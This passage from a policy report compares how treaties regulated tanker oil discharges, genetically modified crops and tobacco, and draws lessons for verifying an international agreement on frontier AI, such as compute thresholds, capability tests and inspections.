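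The *Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* allowed a tanker more than 50 miles from land to release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Closer to land, it could release only water that left no visible trace of oil. The total released over a ballast voyage could not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. If a tanker carries 150,000 tons of crude and 0.3 per cent of it, or 450 tons, stays in the tanks, the crew can release only 150,000 ÷ 15,000 = 10 tons and has to keep almost 98 per cent of the residue on board. These limits took effect only in January 1978, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*.

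### Why captains were rarely caught

Captains had to record their discharges in a book that port officials could read, so the main written evidence came from the captains themselves. Otherwise, somebody had to spot the oil from a ship or an aircraft, and by then the tanker might have left. Even a photograph of a ship trailing oil did not show how many litres it had released per mile.

The limit on total discharge should have been easier to enforce. A tanker that arrived at a loading port with completely clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue, and an inspector could see this without watching the ship at sea. But the loading ports were in oil-exporting countries, most of which cared little about marine pollution, and a port that inspected tankers risked losing their business to a neighbouring port that did not. An oil industry official told Mitchell there was no record of any prosecution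 under this rule.

A government that detected a violation on the high seas had to send its evidence to the flag state, the country that had registered the ship. Flag states earned large fees from registration and could lose them to a more lenient country. Fewer than 15 per cent of the cases referred to them ended in a fine, and the average fine never exceeded $7,000 after 1975.

Load on top spread among the ships whose owners gained from it. An oil company that carried its own oil could save almost $15,000 a trip by keeping the residue. Customers paid independent owners for the oil loaded, not the oil delivered, so dumping the residue cost those owners nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment cited an estimate that the 20 per cent of tankers not using load on top caused 75 per cent of operational discharges. On those figures, the average tanker not using the procedure discharged about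 12 times as much as the average tanker using it.

### American threats and the MARPOL rules

By the early 1970s the United States had replaced Britain as the main advocate of stricter rules. In *Intentional Oil Pollution*, Mitchell (1993) attributes the stronger treaty that followed to American preferences and power, and to more than 15 years' experience with a failed policy.

In 1972 Congress adopted legislation threatening to require costly equipment on every tanker, American or foreign, that entered American ports. It proposed segregated ballast tanks, which have their own pipes and hold only ballast water, so the water never touches the cargo. It also proposed double hulls to reduce spills in accidents.

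Oil companies came to prefer a treaty to a separate American rule, and many shipping states accepted segregated ballast to avoid a more expensive requirement for double bottoms. The 1973 conference adopted the convention now called MARPOL and voted 30 to 7 to require segregated ballast on tankers over 70,000 tons built from 1980 onward. Most owners would not have to pay for this for years because they had just been through a building boom.

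Only three governments had ratified MARPOL when oil pollution from ships came up again. After a winter of tanker accidents, President Jimmy Carter told Congress in March 1977 that he would require segregated ballast on all tankers over 20,000 tons calling at American ports, and double bottoms on new ones. The U.S. Coast Guard (1977) had published proposed rules by July.

The threat led to a second conference in February 1978. Converting an existing tanker to segregated ballast would reduce its cargo capacity by about 15 per cent, and most states objected to the expense. Greece, Norway and Sweden, which had opposed the 1973 rule, now saw an advantage in conversion. If every tanker carried less, the world would need more tankers, and these countries' idle ships could return to service.

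The oil industry offered crude oil washing as an alternative. During unloading, the crew sprays the tanks with some of the cargo instead of seawater, and the residue goes ashore with the rest of the oil. BP used the method on its own tankers to save time on water washing and prevent sludge from building up, according to *Crude Oil Washing* (Barker and Allsop, 1981). The conference gave owners of existing tankers until 1985 to install either system, but required both on large tankers built after 1982.

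Congress legislated only after the treaty compromise, and the *Port and Tanker Safety Act of 1978* became law that October. Official notes in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* describe the American equipment standards as generally consistent with the international ones. Carter did not get the double-bottom requirement he had wanted. The United States had threatened to require segregated ballast on existing tankers, but it put this into statute only after the treaty compromise had addressed it.

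### Who could stop a ship

A tanker owner who wanted to ignore the equipment rules needed a shipyard to build the illegal ship, a classification society to approve it and an insurer to cover it. Classification societies are private bodies that survey ships and certify that they meet technical standards, and insurers rely on their surveys to set premiums. John Foxwell of Shell told Mitchell that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance".

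Each tanker also needed a pollution prevention certificate from its flag state, which could delegate the survey to a classification society. Inspectors in any port could check the certificate and look at the equipment. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European states agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships entering their ports each year. All 14 checked these certificates, although several of their governments had voted against segregated ballast.

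Port states had to detain ships that lacked the required equipment or refuse them entry. Detention cost the operator several thousand dollars a day, and a forced refit could cost millions. No state detained a ship on these grounds until MARPOL took effect in 1983. Mitchell doubts that even the United States would have detained a foreign ship for breaking a purely American rule, since that would have seriously infringed the flag state's sovereignty.

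The discharge limits were production rules for the business of carrying oil, and importers could not test a barrel of oil to find out whether the ship that brought it had polluted the sea. But a tanker is itself a product. Once the rule covered its tanks and pipes, a port official could check compliance by examining the ship, much as a chemist could examine a match.

### Mitchell's comparison

Mitchell compared the two rules because they applied to the same states and tankers in the same years, so differences in national power or interests could not easily explain a gap in compliance. If anything, compliance with the discharge limits should have been higher, because governments had adopted them unanimously and crews could obey them without buying anything.

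For the equipment, he analysed a shipping consultancy's register of the large tankers in service at the end of 1991:

| Year built | Required equipment | Tankers that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Segregated ballast or crude oil washing | 94% |
| 1980–1982 | Segregated ballast | 98% |
| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

Mitchell had no comparable count of discharges. Oil company surveys from 1972 to 1977 showed the companies' own tankers discharging about three times the limit that was to apply from 1978. Independent tankers, two-thirds of the fleet, discharged about 30 times the limit. But the companies stopped their surveys just before the limit took effect. For later years he relied on oil slicks, dead seabirds, admissions by independent owners and two studies by the National Academy of Sciences. The first assumed that 50 per cent of the world's tankers were breaking the total limit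 in 1981, and the second assumed 15 to 20 per cent in 1989.

The comparison is therefore between a good count and rough estimates. The gap in the early 1980s was probably too wide for errors in the estimates to explain, but it may have been much narrower by 1989.

Mitchell also asked how much of the compliance the treaty had caused. Crude oil washing saved a tanker operator about $9,000 a voyage, and many oil companies adopted it before they had to. Segregated ballast saved nothing and added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995). Owners of older tankers, who had a choice, fitted crude oil washing to 89 per cent of them and segregated ballast to only 36 per cent. Yet nearly all the owners who had to install segregated ballast did so, which is the strongest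 evidence in the study that the treaty changed behaviour.

American market power alone does not explain this result well. The United States took less than 20 per cent of the world's oil imports, so owners could have fitted segregated ballast only to the ships they needed for the American trade. Japan, which had opposed the rule, had a larger share of imports, shipbuilding and registrations than the United States.

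### What a certificate did not prove

Most shipping states complained that the equipment wasted money because careful crews could protect the sea equally well for less. Mitchell concedes that the costs may have exceeded the benefits, but he defends the equipment rule, arguing that too few crews obeyed the cheaper discharge limits.

Having the right equipment does not prove that a crew runs a ship cleanly. A crew can leave the crude oil washing machines idle, or wash a tank with seawater and pump the mixture overboard. Segregated ballast is harder to defeat because the ballast water never enters a cargo tank, so it stays clean without the crew's cooperation. Virtually every ship also collects leaked oil in its bilges, as the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) pointed out, and neither system prevents that.

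Accounts of the certificates' reliability varied. Maritime Reporter (1992) carried a warning that classification societies competed so fiercely that most substandard ships could probably find one willing to certify them. But governments' reports show that missing or inaccurate pollution certificates fell from 9 per cent in 1984 to 1 per cent in 1990. Both accounts may be accurate, since even a surveyor who was lenient about rust would be unlikely to overlook missing tanks.

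Mitchell reports that most experts believed intentional discharges had declined since MARPOL took effect. The treaty kept the discharge limits alongside the equipment rules, so an owner with a valid certificate could still be prosecuted for a slick.

### The double hull

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 35,000 tons of oil. After the spill, Congress again considered requiring double hulls, which can keep the cargo in after a minor collision or grounding. This time it did not wait for a conference, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers trading to the United States, including foreign ones.

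The parties to MARPOL followed within two years. In 1992 they adopted regulation 13F, which required new tankers to have double hulls or an approved alternative design. The National Academies list it among the rules meant to reduce both accidental and operational pollution.

This case shows more clearly than the American match ban how a large market can pull a treaty towards its own law. The national law came first, and the treaty rule followed quickly. Shipowners also had a reason to want a common standard, since a tanker may serve many countries during its life. But the accident itself also put pressure on governments. It had alarmed other countries, and a Canadian review panel recommended double hulls for all tankers entering Canadian waters.

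### Checkable stand-ins for AI

Misuse of an AI model, or a loss of control over one, may be as hard to observe as an oil discharge at night. A treaty could instead require things that inspectors can check, such as records of every training run above a compute threshold or storage of model weights on machines with specified security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that many of the ideal verification technologies are not yet feasible, but that physical inspection of data centres can often take their place.

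Every tanker has to enter a port, where inspectors can check it, but a developer that already owns its chips can start a training run without an insurer's approval or an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore separates two tasks: checking that developers used their declared computing power as they claimed, and checking for undeclared use in known or hidden data centres. Tanker inspectors could largely ignore the second task because a supertanker is very hard to operate in secret.

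A developer's own training record is no more reliable than a captain's record book. It would be more reliable if inspectors could repeat parts of the computation and compare the declared total with the data centre's power use. Some security measures are closer to segregated ballast. For example, if the machines holding the weights have only a very slow connection to the outside, a thief would struggle to copy the weights out even if an employee were careless.

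Such a stand-in becomes misleading when a developer can satisfy it without reducing the danger. Marine engineers knew how ballast water became oily, and separate tanks removed the cause. Nobody can explain as fully how a developer might lose control of a model, so a company could have perfect records and excellent security and still train a dangerous model. Security against theft also doesn't stop a developer from misusing its own model.

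The required equipment could also become outdated. A tanker may sail for 30 years with the same tanks, but a new training method could make an AI safeguard irrelevant without invalidating any certificates. Auditors who compete for developers' business would have the same reason to be lenient as classification societies do. A treaty could reduce these risks by keeping a direct prohibition on the dangerous conduct, as MARPOL kept its discharge limits, and by requiring developers to report serious incidents. The parties might then notice if certified developers were still causing harm.

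## Genetically modified organisms: regulating the method or the result

When governments began to regulate genetic engineering in the 1980s, they did not know whether it would do any damage, whereas they had known that oil harmed the sea and argued only about how to stop it. Biologists had learned in the 1970s to move genes between organisms, including species that cannot interbreed, a technique called transgenesis. A modified crop might spread into wild land, pass its genes to a weed or cause allergies, or it might be as harmless as any other new variety. Most of these harms would be slow and hard to trace.

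The technology also had many uses. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists veterinary medicine, plant breeding, food processing and making insulin for diabetics with modified microorganisms that carry human genes. Legislators therefore had to choose a trigger, the fact about an organism that brings it under the rules. They could choose how the organism was made (a production rule) or the characteristics it ended up with (a product rule).

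### An American framework and a European directive

In 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. According to a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) notice in the Federal Register, the framework used existing statutes and divided regulation among existing agencies, chiefly the Environmental Protection Agency, the Food and Drug Administration and the USDA. It assumed that a product's risk depends on its characteristics and intended use, not on the technique used to make it. A genetically modified tomato was therefore treated as a food, and a plant that made its own insecticide raised the same questions as other pesticides.

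For crops, American practice soon departed from this idea. USDA's plant health service, APHIS, had legal power over "plant pests", organisms that injure plants. In 1987 it decided to treat an engineered plant as a possible pest if its makers had used a pest to create it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Nat'l Family Farm Coal. v. Vilsack* (2024), this covered most engineered plants of the time because the usual technique relied on plant-pest material. Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the example of Bt corn, which makes a protein that kills insects. The gene for the protein comes from a soil bacterium that does not harm plants, but developers commonly insert it with *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that does harm them. Although developers first remove this bacterium's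 ability to cause disease, using it still brings the corn under the rule.

The United States is known for regulating the product, but the method used to make its most important engineered products was what triggered its rule. From 1993, however, developers of some crops could notify APHIS instead of getting a permit, and a developer with enough data could petition to have a plant released from the rule altogether.

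The European Community openly made the method the trigger for regulation. Its April 1990 directive on deliberate release covered organisms whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination, and it listed techniques that counted. A developer had to assess the environmental risks and obtain official consent before planting such an organism outdoors or selling it. The directive exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then select the useful plants. Breeders had done this for decades without obvious trouble.

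Europe's trigger was practical because a company always knew which technique it had used, while nobody could list every dangerous trait in advance. Americans usually objected that two plants with the same genes carry the same risk, so a law that requires review of only one wastes effort on it and may overlook the other. Both arguments are sound, and a treaty soon had to accommodate both.

### The Cartagena Protocol

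The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 asked its parties to consider a protocol on the safe transfer of modified organisms. Talks began in 1996, collapsed at Cartagena in Colombia in February 1999 and ended in Montreal in January 2000. By then the governments had formed five groups:

- The Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) consisted of farm exporters who wanted a narrow treaty that would not interrupt the grain trade.
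- The Like-Minded Group, most of the developing countries, wanted broad coverage and a right to refuse imports. Many of its members had no domestic law on the subject.
- The European Union wanted room for precaution and for its own approval system.
- The Compromise Group, including Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland, looked for terms the others could accept.
- The countries of central and eastern Europe negotiated as a fifth group.

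The United States could influence the text but could not join the Protocol, because it had never ratified the parent convention.

The Protocol's definition of a living modified organism combines the two national approaches. The organism must have "a novel combination of genetic material", which concerns the result, "obtained through the use of modern biotechnology", which concerns the method. The Protocol defines modern biotechnology as laboratory techniques on nucleic acids, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families, that overcome natural barriers and that traditional breeders do not use. Because an organism must meet both conditions, the treaty does not cover a new trait produced by radiation, however dangerous it may be. It also does not cover flour and oil, because they are not alive.

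The main procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies to the first shipment of an organism that the importer will release into the environment, such as seed for planting:

1. The exporting country notifies the importing country in writing, or makes its exporter do so, and describes the organism and its risks.
2. The importing country acknowledges the notice within 90 days.
3. It bases its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for.
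4. Within 270 days of the notice it approves the import, with or without conditions, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline.
5. It can change its decision later if new scientific information appears, and the exporter can ask for a review.

Silence does not count as consent at any stage. This protects a small ministry that cannot keep up, though an exporter may wait a long time.

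The Miami Group got its main business, grain for food, feed and processing, exempted from this procedure. A party that approves a modified crop for these uses at home has 15 days to post the decision on an internet database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, and importers then apply their own laws. A shipment needs papers stating that it "may contain" modified organisms. These lighter rules are hard to justify by risk alone, since a kernel of maize sold as feed can grow if it falls off a lorry. Negotiators accepted them because the grain trade mixes harvests from thousands of farms.

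The Protocol also exempts medicines for humans that other international agreements or organisations cover. This matters for live vaccines but not for insulin, which is not a living organism and would have been outside the treaty anyway. Medicines had their own regulators, so the exemption removed a large and popular use from the dispute with little loss of safety.

The Protocol has two precaution clauses, one for seed and one for commodities. Under both, an importing country may act to avoid possible harm even if the extent of that harm is scientifically uncertain. The exporters obtained a passage in the preamble that the Protocol does not change rights under existing agreements, by which they meant world trade law. The next passage adds that this does not make the Protocol subordinate to those agreements, so the negotiators left their disagreement for others to settle.

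The Cartagena Protocol took effect in September 2003 and has more than 170 parties, but Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States have stayed out. In 2000, American, Argentine and Canadian farmers grew almost all the world's commercial modified crops. Because their governments did not join, they had no treaty duty to notify importers or to post approvals. Importers could still apply their own laws at the border, so the treaty kept some of its value, but the exporters lost almost nothing by staying out. Outsiders to the Montreal Protocol had faced the threat of trade bans, while the Cartagena Protocol requires only that trade with outsiders be consistent with its objective.

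### The trade dispute of 2003 to 2006

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about Europe's approval system. In September 2006 the WTO panel found that the European Community had in effect suspended approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also ruled against bans by six member states, because no adequate risk assessment supported them.

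Europe lost the case because its governments had not finished the assessments that their own law required. The panel did not rule against the method trigger, nor did it decide whether modified crops were safe, whether Europe could require approval before sale, or whether modified and conventional crops were "like" products that governments must treat alike. A method trigger can justify assessing a product before it is sold, but it is not a reason to refuse the product after the assessment.

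Staying out of the Cartagena Protocol also helped the complainants before the panel. Europe asked the panel to interpret trade law in light of the Protocol, but the panel held that it was not obliged to, because the complaining states were not parties. The importers therefore got little help from their strongest text on precaution against the exporters it was meant for.

### How the European trigger aged

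In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A breeder can use it to change a few letters of a plant's own genes without leaving foreign DNA behind. Gene editing resembled both the insertion of foreign genes, which the legislators of 1990 had in mind when they wrote about modified organisms, and the random mutation they had in mind when they exempted mutagenesis.

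French farm groups took the question to court, and in July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only older methods of mutagenesis with a long safety record, not those that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001, when the EU updated its directive. The ruling was a reasonable reading of the law, but it produced an odd result. Sørensen (2026) points out in *EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques* that a plant with one precise edit needed the same approval as a transgenic plant, while a plant that breeders had mutated at random with chemicals or radiation did not.

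The law was also difficult to enforce. A laboratory can generally detect a transgene, but no test can tell an edited plant from a conventional one with an identical DNA sequence. The EU's network of testing laboratories reported this in 2023, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) cites the finding as a reason for reform. An edited plant can arrive at the border with no trace of the regulated process, as could the circuit boards that had worried the ozone negotiators.

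The new regulation passed on 17 June 2026. It covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, meaning changes at chosen places in the genome, or by cisgenesis, meaning the insertion of genes that breeders could also have introduced by crossing. It divides them into two categories. A category 1 plant is exempt from the rules on modified organisms if it meets these limits:

| Change to the plant | Limit for category 1 |
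|---|---|
| Substituted or inserted DNA, by targeted mutagenesis | 20 nucleotides (DNA letters) per change |
| Deleted DNA, by targeted mutagenesis | Any length |
| Changes by targeted mutagenesis within one protein-coding sequence | 3 |
| DNA inserted by cisgenesis | Any length, if it comes from the breeders' gene pool and does not create a new kind of gene |
| All changes together | 20 per single set of chromosomes |

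The last limit rises with the number of genome copies, so bread wheat, which has six, is allowed three times as many changes as a plant with two. A plant that exceeds any limit falls into category 2 and still needs a risk assessment and authorisation. So does any edited plant meant to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide.

The reform still regulates plants partly by how they are made, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* described it as regulating the final plant's characteristics instead of the process used to create it. Officials begin with the method, because the limits apply only to plants made by the two named techniques. Transgenic plants stay under the old law whatever their traits. A category 1 plant may be identical to a conventional one, but its breeder needs an official declaration, its seed bags need a label and organic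 farmers may not grow it. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", but the new rule does not cover tolerant crops that were bred conventionally.

The numerical limits are a proxy for whether nature or a conventional breeder could have produced the same result, not for danger. A plant with a 21-letter insertion is not known to be riskier than one with a 20-letter insertion, and officials who check the limits do not assess risk. This is a defensible compromise, since officials can count changes before a field trial, when there is no evidence yet of how the plant behaves. The Commission can also revise the limits as science advances, without a new act of Parliament.

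According to the European Commission, the reform entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old rules until then. The reform will therefore apply 16 years after the publication on CRISPR. Regnault-Roger and colleagues note that edited animals and microorganisms still have no separate regulatory route.

The Cartagena Protocol has not changed with European law. Its parties have long disagreed about whether a small edit creates a "novel combination". The preamble of the new EU regulation would exempt category 1 plants even from the EU's rules on exporting modified organisms. An importing country could still treat category 1 seed as a living modified organism and expect a notification that European law does not require. Changing the protocol's definition would take an amendment and a new round of ratifications.

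### The American trait rule and its defeat

The American trigger became outdated because it still covered plants that posed no pest risk and missed plants that had been engineered without using a pest. APHIS warned in 2017 that potentially harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation". It had been trying to replace the rule since 2004. A 2008 proposal drew more than 88,000 comments, and APHIS withdrew it in 2015. It withdrew another in 2017, within a year of publishing it.

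In May 2020, APHIS adopted a rule under which it assessed plants by the trait the developer had added and the biochemical mechanism by which that trait worked. Once APHIS had found a combination of plant, trait and mechanism harmless, later plants with the same combination were exempt. The rule also exempted plants that conventional breeders could have produced.

Farm and food safety groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck down the whole rule. He did so because APHIS had failed to explain two of its decisions, not because the rule regulated by trait. First, APHIS had said for years that it needed to consider whether an engineered plant might become a noxious weed, then dropped that plan without addressing its own earlier concerns. Second, it had justified the exemption for conventional breeding with a 1989 study, without mentioning a 2002 National Academy of Sciences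 study that rejected the assumption that all conventionally bred crops carry acceptable risks.

The judge upheld APHIS's reasoning on the trait exemptions and its decision to stop requiring field-test data for its reviews. The 2002 study had called genetic engineering a "useful and justifiable regulatory trigger" because there was no scientific basis for exempting any engineered plant before an initial look. APHIS disagreed, relying on 30 years of assessments under the petition process, and the judge accepted that this was enough. The trait rule therefore depended on evidence that the method rule had forced developers to produce. If APHIS had started with traits in 1987, it would have had little basis for deciding which ones were harmless.

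USDA's pre-2020 trigger for regulation is back in force. The ruling did not change earlier decisions, including exemptions for at least 99 plants, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA reverts to pre-2020 regulatory framework for genetically engineered organisms*. In May 2026, USDA asked the public whether it should still distinguish engineered from conventional organisms, as National Law Review's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) reported.

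Developers are petitioning under the restored rule. One of them, Mozza Foods, has a soybean that makes cow's milk proteins. According to the petition, which Duane Morris summarised in November 2026, the soybean is regulated because Mozza used *Agrobacterium* to insert the genes and because short sequences from that bacterium and a plant virus remain in the soybean's DNA. The milk proteins, which are what most people would want to know about, are not why it is regulated.

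Canada regulates "plants with novel traits" regardless of how they were produced, so its law also covers plants made by conventional mutagenesis. But officials and breeders have to decide what counts as novel, and a breeder may not know until late in development whether the law applies.

### Training method and measured capability

A treaty on frontier AI could likewise apply based on how a developer trained a model or on what the model can do. A rule based on training might set a compute threshold for every model trained from scratch. The developer would know before starting whether the rule applied, and a government could act before anybody knew what the model could do. That is a large advantage for regulating a technology whose worst harms have not happened yet.

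Such a trigger would probably become outdated faster than the plant rules did. The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but that would not help if developers changed their methods. Developers can train an existing model further, teach a small model to imitate a larger one, or let a model compute for longer before it answers. A law written around one large initial training run could miss all of these, just as APHIS's rule missed crops made without a plant pest.

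A capability trigger would apply to any model that passed certain tests, such as a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. It follows the danger more closely and does not depend on the training method. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so this trigger cannot stop a dangerous training run from starting. A company may also use the model internally, or thieves may steal it, before the tests are finished. Poor tests may miss an ability that users discover later. APHIS could do without field trials because it had decades of experience with familiar traits in familiar crops. AI regulators have only a few years of test results, and they worry most about models that can do something new.

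Negotiators might borrow the European idea of equivalence and exempt any model no more capable than those already in public use. This would spare most developers, but it assumes that the risk from existing models is acceptable, and somebody would have to show that. Judge Donato found the same weakness in the American exemption for conventional breeding.

The history of modified crops favours using both triggers in sequence. A broad training trigger would oblige a developer to notify the authorities and test the model. Depending on the results, the developer would then face stricter duties or none. Regulators would collect the evidence they need to narrow the training trigger later, but they might never narrow it. American developers still file petitions about a disarmed bacterium nearly 40 years after APHIS adopted the rule. An AI treaty would therefore need a fixed date for reviewing the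 trigger.

An AI treaty would also need a rule for descendants, the models made by modifying an approved one. Under the new European law, the offspring of a category 1 plant keep its status if breeders produce them by ordinary crossing, but a further edit requires another check. Developers constantly modify each other's models, and a treaty that cleared a model permanently would also clear versions that nobody had tested. Both the trigger and the rule for descendants belong in an annex that the parties can revise by vote. The Cartagena negotiators put their definition in the body of the treaty, where it has stayed since 2000.

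## Tobacco: a treaty assembled from tested national measures

In May 2003 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the organisation's first treaty. It entered into force in February 2005 and now has more than 180 parties. Its negotiators knew far more about their subject than the Cartagena negotiators knew about modified crops. Smoking kills more than half of long-term smokers and about seven million people a year, according to *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024). Governments had also spent decades learning how to get people to smoke less.

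The word "framework" in the treaty's name is misleading. WHO first planned a general convention that left the duties to protocols, as the ozone convention did, but Zhou (2020) points out that the finished treaty contains most of the duties itself. British American Tobacco lost a case in Kenya in which it argued that a framework convention imposed no real obligations.

### National laws behind the articles

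Norway banned tobacco advertising in 1975, and other countries followed. Article 13 of the convention then required parties to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years, as far as their constitutions allow. At least 68 countries now have comprehensive bans, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026). Shipton recalls in *Building Effective Coalitions for the Pandemic Accord* that even in 2003, researchers disagreed about whether bans reduced smoking. Delegates could still agree on a strong article because nobody could seriously dispute that smoking kills.

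The origins of Article 11, on health warnings, are clearer. In 2000 Canada became the first country to require large pictures of the damage smoking does, covering half of the front and back of the packet. A European directive of 2001 required text on at least 30 per cent of the front. Article 11 gives parties three years to introduce warnings, which should cover 50 per cent or more of the main surfaces "but not less than 30%", as quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and may include pictures. The two figures match the Canadian and European laws so closely that the negotiators probably chose them so that both laws could remain in place.

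Taxes had the best evidence. Paraje and colleagues write that the convention drew on work with the World Bank, which had identified higher tobacco taxes as the single most effective measure. Canada had raised its taxes steeply in the 1980s and early 1990s, and smoking fell. Smugglers then brought so many untaxed cigarettes across the American border that the government cut the tax in 1994. Yet Article 6, on price and tax, is one of the convention's weaker articles, recommending tax increases but leaving each party free to set its own rates, since governments guard their power to tax.

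The negotiators had no complete national model to copy for smoke-free public places. Ireland did not ban smoking in all enclosed workplaces, including pubs, until 2004. Article 8 therefore requires "effective" protection without defining it. The parties clarified the term in 2007 by adopting guidelines stating that only completely smoke-free indoor places protect people.

Most of the tested laws came from rich countries. *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (Yach, Latif and Yurekli, 2019) gives examples of some that worked poorly elsewhere. Large picture warnings on packets do little in India, where shops sell cigarettes singly, and smuggling has weakened the effect of high taxes in Turkey.

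### The Framework Convention Alliance

China, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States did not support the treaty. Many delegates who supported it came from health ministries and had never negotiated a treaty. Shipton found that at the six negotiating sessions, between 34 and 39 per cent of delegations had neither a lawyer nor a diplomat with treaty experience.

Campaigners supplied much of what those delegations lacked. The Framework Convention Alliance, a coalition that grew to about 500 organisations, held seminars, drafted provisions, briefed delegates and published a newsletter every morning of the talks. It also monitored the tobacco companies and publicly shamed governments that took their side. Before the 2004 signature deadline, its members went door to door among the UN missions in New York, and later gave small grants to national campaigns for ratification.

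Gregory Jacob, a member of the US delegation who disagreed with many of the Alliance's positions, wrote that the groups "exerted tremendous influence over the course of the negotiations". His account is stronger evidence than most praise for the Alliance, which comes from its supporters. The groups also had help from WHO. Its head, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had made the treaty a priority, and its practice of negotiating by region left the opponents outnumbered within their own regions.

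### Shielding policy from the industry

By 1997, Philip Morris had hired consultants to study the planned treaty. The consultants thought it unrealistic to stop the talks and advised the company to influence the text through friendly governments, according to *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a page on the industry-tracking website TobaccoTactics. Tobacco companies cultivated Japan and Malawi, among others, and some governments put company representatives on their delegations.

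Article 5.3 was the answer to this. It obliges parties, within the limits of their own law, to keep the industry's commercial interests from influencing their policies on tobacco. Guidelines from 2008 tell governments to:

- meet companies only when necessary and disclose the meetings
- reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with them
- prevent conflicts of interest among officials
- treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other.

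The parties also apply the rule to their own meetings. Burci notes in *Global health disruptors* that they exclude the public from many sessions to keep industry representatives out, which he calls unprecedented at the UN. But the last guideline is hard to follow where the state is the main seller, as in China.

### Why cigarettes stayed legal

The convention deals with demand in Articles 6 to 14 and with supply in Articles 15 to 17. The demand articles cover taxes, smoke-free places, the contents of cigarettes, warnings, advertising and help with quitting. The supply articles cover smuggling, sales to minors and alternative work for tobacco growers. No article limits how many cigarettes a factory can make. WHO (2003) presented the focus on demand as a break with earlier drug treaties, which had concentrated on supply.

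Negotiators had good reasons for this balance. About a billion people smoked, many of them addicted, and a ban on manufacture would have given criminals an enormous market. Closing one country's factories would have achieved little while factories elsewhere could supply the same smokers. China had a state tobacco industry, and several poorer countries depended on the crop, so they would not have joined a treaty against manufacture. Nearly all the national laws that had proved successful also dealt with demand. The drawback was that the companies survived and had the money to look for new smokers in countries with weaker rules.

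Smuggling was the exception, because it undermined the taxes. In Seoul in November 2012, the parties adopted the *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties, 2012). According to the European Commission's summary (2013), governments must license or otherwise approve everyone who makes, imports or exports tobacco products or the machines for making them. Everyone in the supply chain must check their customers. Within five years of the protocol's entry into force, the parties must also set up a worldwide system to track and trace the goods, so that officials who seize a smuggled packet can find out where it left the legal trade.

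Shipton observes that governments could not regulate the supply chain without involving the industry. The protocol therefore permits contact but limits it. WHO FCTC's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products Overview* (2018) stresses that a party may not delegate its tracking duties to tobacco companies. TobaccoTactics' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* quotes the rule that a party's tracking officials may deal with these companies "only to the extent strictly necessary".

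The protocol entered into force in September 2018, almost six years after its adoption. Burci counted 48 parties the following month, compared with 181 for the convention. The parties have since urged one another to speed up licensing and tracking, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat.

### What the measures achieved

Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention*, tested whether countries that adopted the convention's main measures went on to smoke less. They took WHO data on 126 countries and counted how many of five measures each country had in place at the strictest level in 2007 and in 2014:

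| Measure at the strictest level | Countries in 2007 | Countries in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes of at least 75% of the retail price | 3 | 28 |
| All public places smoke-free | 7 | 35 |
| Large warnings with pictures | 7 | 32 |
| Complete advertising ban | 4 | 16 |
| Paid help with quitting and a free quit line | 10 | 20 |

They then compared the change in this count with how much the share of adults and older teenagers who smoked changed between 2005 and 2015. For each added measure, smoking fell by a further 1.57 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 2.51). After they adjusted for region, income and treaty membership, the figure was 0.94 points (0.13 to 1.76).

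Average smoking across the 126 countries fell from 24.7 to 22.2 per cent, a drop of 2.55 points. The countries added 100 strict measures, or about 0.8 per country. Multiplying 0.8 by the two estimates gives about 1.25 and 0.75 points, so the measures might account for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the decline. This assumes that the measures caused the difference, but the study could not rule out that governments may have passed strict laws because voters were already turning against smoking.

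### Whether the treaty made a difference

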